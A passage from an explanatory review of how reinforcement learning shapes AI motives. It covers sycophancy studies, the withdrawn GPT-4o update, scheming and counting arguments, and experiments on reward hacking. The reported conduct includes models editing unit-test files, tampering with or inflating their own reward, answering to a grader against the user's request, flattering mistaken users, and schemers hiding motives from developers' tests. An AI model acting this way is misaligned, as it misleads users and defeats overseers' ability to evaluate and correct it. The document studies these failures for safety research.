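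$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta),$$

and since the first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best choice is the one that makes the second term zero, which is $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

Now let $g(y)$ be any feature of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. (Agreement does correlate with reward on many prompts.) As $\beta$ increases, $\log\pi_\beta(y)$ changes at the rate $r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\beta[r]$, where $\mathbb{E}_\beta$ is an average under $\pi_\beta$. An answer therefore becomes more common as long as its reward is above the current average. Multiplying this rate by $g(y)\,\pi_\beta(y)$ and adding up over all answers gives

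$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]=\mathbb{E}_\beta[g\,r]-\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(g,r).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to earn more reward, whether or not the feature is part of the reward function. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a related result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for the total change between the starting policy and any given $\beta$. Biologists use an equation of the same form. In the version given in *The Price equation program* (2018), selection changes a trait's average by the trait's covariance with fitness, if offspring inherit the trait unchanged.

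Three invented features show how the rule works. The first is present in half of a model's answers and adds 0.2 to the reward of any answer that has it. The second is also present in half of the answers but adds no reward of its own. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 70% of answers with the feature are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. The third also adds 0.2 to the reward, but only one answer in a thousand has it at the start of training.

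| Share of answers with the feature | Start | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 to the reward, common | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Goes with correctness, common | 50% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Adds 0.2 to the reward, rare | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% |

Both common features start with a covariance of 0.05, so they begin to spread at the same rate. The feature that only goes with correctness soon stops spreading, because once nearly every answer is correct, answers with the feature no longer earn more than answers without it. So we can predict from the initial covariance which way a tendency will first move, but not how far it will go. Shapira and colleagues show that even the direction can reverse. At large $\beta$, a few answers with the feature can dominate if their rewards are extremely high, even when answers with the feature earn less on average.

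The rare feature spreads slowly because the covariance also depends on how much the starting policy varies. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues find that the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that have the feature at the start. If a model almost always or almost never does something, weak selection hardly changes how often it does it, whatever the reward.

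### From answers to motives

Applying the formula to motives is only an analogy, because motives aren't answers and a network doesn't contain a list of them with a probability for each. The analogy is still useful for judging how much an initial advantage matters. Suppose one test in ten is faulty and the reward is the share of tests passed. An agent that wants correct code then scores 0.1 less than an agent that wants to pass tests. If the starting model favours the intended motive by 9 to 1, the odds in its favour at pressure $\beta$ are $9e^{-0.1\beta}$ to 1. The odds are even at $\beta=\ln 9/0.1$, or about 22, and 9 to 1 against the intended motive at about 44.

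A developer can reach such values without ever setting a weak penalty. Training often happens in rounds, and the penalty in each round may measure drift from the previous round's result. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the values of $\beta$ add up across rounds, so five rounds at $\beta=5$ with the same reward are in theory equivalent to one at $\beta=25$.

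In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that fits the analogy almost literally. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labelled A and refuses if they are labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers.

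The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The reinforcement learning included no B-labelled questions, and the reward did not depend on the character's name. The training therefore never rewarded refusing B-labelled questions, but this tendency spread because it belonged to the character that earned the reward. The researchers designed both characters and had the model state which one was answering, so the experiment shows that selection can work this way but not how often it does in ordinary training.

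Barzdukas and colleagues also prove two results about an idealized model in which ordinary gradient updates can change only how often each fixed policy is used. Policies that earn less than the best one die out. If several are equally good, whichever has an early lead extends it, because the policy used more often also receives larger updates. A small initial preference can therefore grow into a large one. Under the exponential formula, policies with equal reward instead keep their starting ratio, so the starting point matters there too.

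In another of their experiments, three characters answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026, and made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training examples respectively. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 raised the 2025 character's share to 81%, although the 2026 character answered those questions equally well. A further round on questions labelled 2026 raised the 2026 character's share to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

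### Simplicity and counting

*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* is a research agenda on which policy a language model learns by default when several fit the training almost equally well. One suggested factor is the starting state, since a model may learn a policy more easily if it already has circuits it can reuse. People have also proposed more general tie-breakers for choosing between reward-seekers, schemers and mixtures.

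One unrewarded tendency that optimisation may favour is simplicity. A single goal that applies everywhere may take up less of a network than a separate motive for each kind of task, which would favour reward-seekers and schemers over models with a mixture of motives. General motives may also get more practice. When the agent meets a new kind of task, a narrow motive from an old task doesn't help, but wanting reward does, so the update strengthens that desire again. This argument is more convincing when training is varied, because a few narrow motives are enough if a developer uses only a few reward functions.

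It is hard to say what counts as simple. Belrose and Pope point out that if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things, calling a motive simple only repeats that it is likely. The alternative is to measure what networks learn readily. Brown and Young did this for colours and shapes in their mazes, but we can't tell from their measurements whether a language model learns reward-seeking more readily than scheming.

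The counting argument compares how many possible goals schemers and non-schemers could have. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by Belrose and Pope, reasons that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

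Belrose and Pope answer that a parallel argument would wrongly predict that networks fail on new data. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that gets those 992 right can do anything on the other pairs, so functions that fail on new sums vastly outnumber those that can add. Networks can also represent solutions that fail on new data. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, where ordinary training from the same data reached 98.5% accuracy.

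This is a good objection to counting every possibility equally, but two replies limit what it proves. First, simple functions correspond to far more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones do, so a count of weight settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. A counting argument for scheming therefore has to weight each goal by how readily networks learn it, and no one has reliable estimates of that. Second, addition differs from scheming because an agent that understands its training can serve any long-term goal by behaving well until training ends, so its good behaviour does little to narrow down its goal. The commenter who made this second point added that such scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents and may be a poor description of current language models.

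Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument only removes one reason to expect scheming, so it can't justify a number that low. They also offer some evidence that scheming is unlikely, including that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. But the Gemma model learned from 1,500 examples to answer or refuse depending on one letter in a label. This tendency is evidently not hard to overcome with explicit examples, though it may still make scheming unlikely to arise without them.

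### Speed, exploration and the order of training

Scheming also takes more computation than wanting reward, since a schemer has to work out each time that earning reward serves its long-term goal. A habit that fits the task takes less than either. If training favours fast computations, it should favour mixtures of habits most and schemers least. One commenter on the behavioural selection model objected that slowness counts against a pattern only by lowering its reward, so speed would be part of selection and not a separate tie-breaker. The objection holds when developers penalize long answers. But, as Mallen replied, a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before each token, whatever the reward. The argument from speed is weaker for a model that reasons at length in text, or for a schemer that relies on habits and reconsiders only occasionally.

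Exploration probably matters more for current models. Training can't reinforce behaviour a model never tries, and in the exponential formula an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero for every $\beta$. Mallen and Shlegeris think many models finish training without learning some kinds of reward hacking that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

Earlier events in training can also affect what a model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a model that tries a crude hack early, gets caught and penalized several times, and never tries anything similar again, although a subtler version would have earned more. The exponential formula can't represent this effect because it depends only on the starting policy, the reward and the total pressure. Real training departs from the formula. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from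 Human Feedback* compared training in several rounds with a single run under a weaker penalty. Both models scored about the same on the reward model, as the formula predicts, but the model trained in rounds did significantly better on the true reward.

Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest that the order of training stages matters but isn't decisive. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Yet across all the agents, a version of their prediction model that ignored order was nearly as accurate as the full version.

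### When a means becomes an end

A schemer seeks reward only as a means to another goal and would stop if it found a better route to that goal, but it may never find one in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that the reasoning linking reward to the long-term goal might then disappear through disuse, leaving an agent that pursues reward for its own sake. The maze agent that hoarded keys also valued a means beyond its usefulness, though nothing suggests that it originally wanted chests.

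Selection alone would not cause this under the covariance rule. A computation that never affects an answer has no covariance with reward, so reward neither strengthens nor weakens it. Something else would have to gradually remove it, such as weight decay (a common setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights) or side effects of updates to other computations. Mallen also notes that the argument doesn't favour influence-seekers over schemers, because an influence-seeker's willingness to sacrifice reward would go unused in training too.

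### How testing and retraining add a second pressure

Developers usually test a model before release, and they retrain it or hold it back if they dislike the results. A motive therefore has to survive selection by these tests as well as by reward, and the two pressures can conflict. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. For instance, they might give it full control of its own training inside an isolated computer system. An agent that cares only about its current reward would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then retrain it. An influence-seeker or a schemer would decline in order to be deployed. Reward-seeking is therefore no longer optimal once the graph includes developers' tests.

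The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who repeatedly train against a failed test may teach the model to stop believing it. Under the covariance rule, passing the test becomes a second reward. Passing correlates with good motives, but also with recognizing tests and hiding bad motives, so retraining can strengthen any of these. Mallen and Shlegeris think something similar happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have become more aware of evaluations because its training resembled them too closely. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training. But if those tests keep revealing bad motives, they still have to choose between releasing the model, training against the warning signs and falling behind competitors.

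### What the model leaves out

Mallen regards reflection as the most important omission from the behavioral selection model. A capable system might think about its own aims and revise them, and Mallen says in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that this could be the main cause of AI motives. The behavioral selection model also omits culture. Copies of an AI that share a memory or exchange messages could pass on ideas that no training step rewarded, much as people get many of their motives from society and not from natural selection. The behavioral selection model is also of little use if motives depend heavily on the exact sequence of updates, or if advanced AI systems one day design their successors' motives in fine detail.

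Developers now shape a model's motives partly by training it on text about the character they want it to have. One reader doubted that such training fits a theory about the consequences of actions. Mallen replied that the graph can represent any process of selection, though this one might be complicated. Even if so, the graph for the coding agent doesn't help predict which traits a model will pick up from a written description of its character.

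## Is sycophancy unrewarded, or rewarded without anyone noticing?

Developers generally say they want their assistants to be helpful and honest. Neither aim calls for *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, but assistants trained on human feedback show it anyway. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and the assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it.

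Sycophancy lets us compare two objectives that people often conflate. The *stated objective* is the developer's written aim, and the *effective objective* is whatever raises the score in practice. In RLHF, a gap between them can arise in the raters' choices or in the reward model, and optimisation can then amplify its effect. Researchers have measured each step separately.

### What raters choose

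Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a simple formula to the raters' choices:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big).$$

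Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much raters cared about the feature, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured more truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

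This analysis doesn't separate agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, where they audited three datasets. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

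| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the agreement that raters prefer is therefore agreement with true claims. Confirming a correct claim is often part of a good answer, so the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is only partly right to class sycophancy, along with wordiness, as a surface trait that goes with high scores without causing success. But a reward model trained on the raters' judgments may still learn that agreement is good in general, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

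Bias towards agreement also seems to depend on the raters' situation. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will like an answer that repeats it. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

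### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model usually assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Turned round, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $y_1$ be an answer that agrees with it and $y_0$ one that corrects it. If the raters' choices fit the assumption exactly, agreeing answers have an average reward advantage of

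$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ is the share of raters who would choose the agreeing answer.

$\Delta$ can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but $\Delta$ is about −0.09, so correcting answers earn slightly more reward on average.

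Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's wrong belief. For each question that included such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. Corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but sycophantic answers scored higher for roughly 30–40%.

Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception, and compared a persuasive sycophantic answer with a truthful one. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, though this may partly reflect a bias toward detail, because the bare corrections had none. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The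 test was deliberately severe, since another reward model had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters without internet access also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

### What optimisation adds

Under the covariance rule, pushing harder for reward should increase agreement where agreement earns more and reduce it elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They first used answers from a different model to sort the prompts by whether agreement or correction earned more. As N grew, the picked answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement earned more and less sycophantic on the others. Measuring the reward before optimisation therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

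The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts, which may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model came to give more biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes more often. When the text that the reward model scored included a request for truthful answers, it picked less sycophantic ones. The reward model could evidently identify better answers that its ordinary scores did not favour.

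### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Lambert's *Over Optimization* quotes a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet"; the model congratulated them on stepping into something very big. According to OpenAI, the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

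OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't publish an experiment separating their effects.

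The update did well on the standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded well. Their response was weak evidence, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn users' approval would tend to do well in them whether or not its advice was good.

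OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Nobody could have predicted the problem from the Model Spec. OpenAI might have predicted the direction of the change, though probably not its size, if it had checked whether thumbs-up ratings favour agreement with mistaken users.

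### Was it there before the raters?

RLHF can amplify sycophancy without being its source. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models short self-descriptions by users with views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked the models which of two answers they agreed with. Larger models sided with the user more often. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that large pretrained models already did this, and that RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. Sharma and colleagues give human preferences a larger role, but they also found sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning and concluded that earlier training stages probably contributed.

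In the 2023 post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran part of Perez and colleagues' test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. A commenter suggested that Perez and colleagues' supposedly untuned models might already have been fine-tuned to imitate a polite assistant, but also noted a passage suggesting that they were true base models.

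Yao and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that people use one word for two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the model's own answer led the suggested one, both without the claim ($\text{gap}_0$) and with it ($\text{gap}$):

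$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}.$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A base model with a lead of 1 will switch after a push of 2, while a finished assistant with a lead of 5 will keep its answer after a push of 3, even though the claim influenced it more. Post-training made every model firmer in its original answers, so counting changed answers can make a finished assistant look less sycophantic than it is.

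Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and a professor's claims did so more than an unreliable stranger's. The ten main comparisons between kinds of claim came out the same way in base models and the finished models trained from them in 196 of 200 cases. When the user objected to an answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the finished models gave up more than half of their weakly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. Perez and colleagues had measured whether models agreed with a view stated in the prompt, whereas studies that attributed sycophancy to post-training had often measured whether models abandoned an answer after an objection.

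Post-training includes SFT and preference training, which may contribute differently to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests at each stage of training of three open models. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Emotional validation of users rose sharply during SFT in every model family.

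The raters may still be partly responsible. Other language models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so the new models could have picked up the human taste for agreement from that data. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the recipes for those other models are secret. Their base models also gave up correct answers far more often than those of Yao and colleagues, perhaps because their later rebuttals included arguments and citations.

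In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. They used short moral stories, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had a user disagree. In most models, the tendency to give way was present before post-training. Late in pretraining, OLMo 3 7B was 24 percentage points more likely to abandon the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. Soon after the developers added instruction-style data, the difference was 59 points.

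Post-training mostly determined which questions a model answered sycophantically. When predicting these questions for Tülu 3 8B, using its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Two models with similar average sycophancy can therefore fail on different questions, so a developer can't safely assume that an audit of one applies to the other.

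### Is it a character from the training text?

These results suggest a rival explanation, that a model learns a flattering *persona* from text and later training brings it out. A persona is a character, with its typical traits, that a model can represent and act as. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that directions in OLMo 3 7B's internal activations corresponding to traits such as sycophancy formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still changed its behaviour.

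That shows the model had an early representation of sycophancy, as one would expect of anything that learns to predict human conversation, but not that it was inclined to flatter. Researchers disagree about how much later training changes the representation. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) presents post-training as tuning a mechanism that exists after pretraining, and warns that comparing models only in chat format can make the mechanism look new. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) finds, across five model families, that alignment tuning largely shapes the representation.

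The deference that Yao and colleagues saw in base models is weak support for the idea that models inherit a drive to flatter. If a document says that a professor chose B, B is a sensible guess at what comes next, and a reader who wanted only the truth would also trust a professor more than a stranger. Yang and colleagues provide more direct support. They scored training datasets by how strongly each activated a sycophancy direction, and persona-based SFT datasets tended to score high. But high-scoring examples often contained words like "pleased" and "glad", so the score may partly measure cheerfulness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

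Some sycophancy probably comes with the friendly character that developers deliberately train. But a persona learned in pretraining can't by itself explain why training the same starting model on different preference data produces very different amounts of sycophancy.

### Preference data with no flattery in it

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such a difference in OLMo 3 7B. Its developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. After the model answered a question correctly, a user objected in one of 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues used a different test and found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage,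 so the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure.

The preference data contained no visible examples of a model giving in to a mistaken user. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 involved a user correcting a fact. In about half of the data, however, Qwen3-32B had written every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on this half, it was sycophantic 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%.

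Blank and colleagues base their explanation on what DPO rewards. If one model $C$ writes all the chosen answers and another model $R$ writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices is $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$, which is high for any answer that $C$ is more likely to give than $R$, whatever the reason. They therefore predicted that the new model's sycophancy would depend on how much more often teacher $C$ is sycophantic than teacher $R$. If $C$ is sycophantic at a rate of $s_C$ and $R$ at a rate of $s_R$, the new model's rate should rise with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$. Across 15 pairs of teachers, this quantity accounted for 76% of the variation. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, which supports the idea that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters.

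No one could have found this by reading the examples. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had flagged made little difference, although the method works for other behaviours. A developer could have anticipated the problem by testing the two teachers for sycophancy before generating any data.

### Auditing the score

Sometimes reading the training objective is enough to see that it rewards sycophancy. Many developers now have a language model judge answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 desirable values without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model against each rubric, and against a matching rubric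 that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics for the desirable values had produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites in all 20 cases, averaging 39.9% compared with 36.9%. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. For 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the difference varied.

An audit can also lead to a correction. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that prevents amplification:

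$$\lambda^{\star}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m^{1}}{m^{0}}\right\}.$$

Here $m^1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m^0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. For example, if agreement always adds 0.2 to the reward, the penalty is 0.2. Shapira and colleagues haven't yet trained a model this way. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and it only keeps sycophancy at its starting level, so any sycophancy from earlier training would remain.

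Recent assistants vary widely in how often they agree inappropriately with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have newer successors, and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88% of test messages. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An audit of the reward alone could miss this effect, because the profile is added only after training.

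## Do flawed rewards produce a drive for reward itself?

A flawed reward can favour a specific behaviour, such as flattery. A model could also learn the general strategy of working out what its *grader* rewards and supplying it. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a test suite or a reward model. This strategy is hard to spot in conversations, because an answer that pleases the user usually also scores well. In coding tasks, an answer can more often score well without doing what the user wants, and the grader may be a program that the model can find, read or even change.

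### Hacking, tampering and seeking

*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. *Reward tampering* means changing the mechanism that computes the reward. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both learned to edit the files containing the tests. *Reward-seeking* means that a model chooses actions according to what it believes the grader rewards. In one test, the user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

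None of these implies another. Training can strengthen a habit of skipping hard tests or editing test files because it raises the score, and a model can have either habit without thinking about a grader. A reward-seeker with a sound grader has no flaw to exploit, so it does the task well. The checkpoint that answered 4 did not tamper with the scoring mechanism.

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or only to protect another goal. A schemer therefore counts, at least while it thinks a grader has power over it. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with context. A model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but never in ordinary conversation.

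### A curriculum from flattery to tampering

Practice at one kind of exploitation might still lead to another. Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment on language model assistants. They trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring, from simple gaming such as flattery to more serious manipulation. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, success at the easier tasks made models more likely to exploit the later ones. In some cases the models also tampered with their own reward, although their training had not included this.

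The tampering was rare, which makes it poor evidence of a drive, since a model that wanted reward and knew how to get it would presumably tamper most of the time, unless it feared the consequences. A low rate can still matter, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only if the model sometimes does it, as these models now did. The researchers had made the environments exploitable on purpose, so we can't use their results to estimate how often ordinary training leads to tampering.

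### Models that grade themselves

A model that sets its own reward needs no skill to tamper with it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies this case. *Wireheading* means taking control of one's own reward signal. The name comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

They first prove that wireheading is the best policy under simple assumptions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action $a_w$, such as awarding oneself full marks, is always available and always earns 1. Honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per step. If $\gamma$ is the discount on each later step, awarding full marks forever earns $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. A step of honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards, so the advantage of $a_w$ over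 honest work is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0 .$$

This result concerns the best possible policy, not the one training will find, so Africa and Ting also ran an experiment. They used REINFORCE to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but an outside measure of quality determined the reward.

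When the models' grades for their own summaries set their reward, those grades were about 0.92 above the measured quality, compared with about 0.55 when the grades had no effect. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a version trained without self-grading. Grades for film reviews were inflated much less, by about 0.20, perhaps because the right answer is clearer. Mistral learned to inflate its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

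Some of the inflation on summaries may come from measuring quality with ROUGE. ROUGE counts word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words can get a low score. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is therefore a better estimate of the effect of controlling the reward.

The covariance rule accounts for this effect. When the grade is the reward, the covariance between them is the variance of the grades, which is positive as long as the grades vary. Training therefore pushes grades up regardless of the answers. The effect was predictable from the objective, which rewarded only high grades. The experiment doesn't show that the models wanted reward, because a habit of writing high numbers would produce the same results.

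A model can also favour its own work when it isn't setting its own reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Developers who use a model to grade its successors could pass on such a bias without noticing.

### Why one instilled belief is not enough

Researchers can distinguish a habit from a drive for reward by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. The obvious way is to describe the grader in the prompt, but capable models may recognize this as a test. In one such experiment, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward it for that. Another model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

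Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented texts that treat a claim as true. They wrote about 4,600 documents for each belief, some 10 million tokens in all. One is an invented transcript of a company meeting in which OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks a commitment. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer and never how AI models respond, because a model could simply imitate any behaviour they described.

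Their first attempts instilled one belief at a time and failed. The researchers trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law and began writing comprehensions. Models trained to please other parties made similar inferences, so their behaviour changed about as much whichever party the documents described.

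### The grader gap
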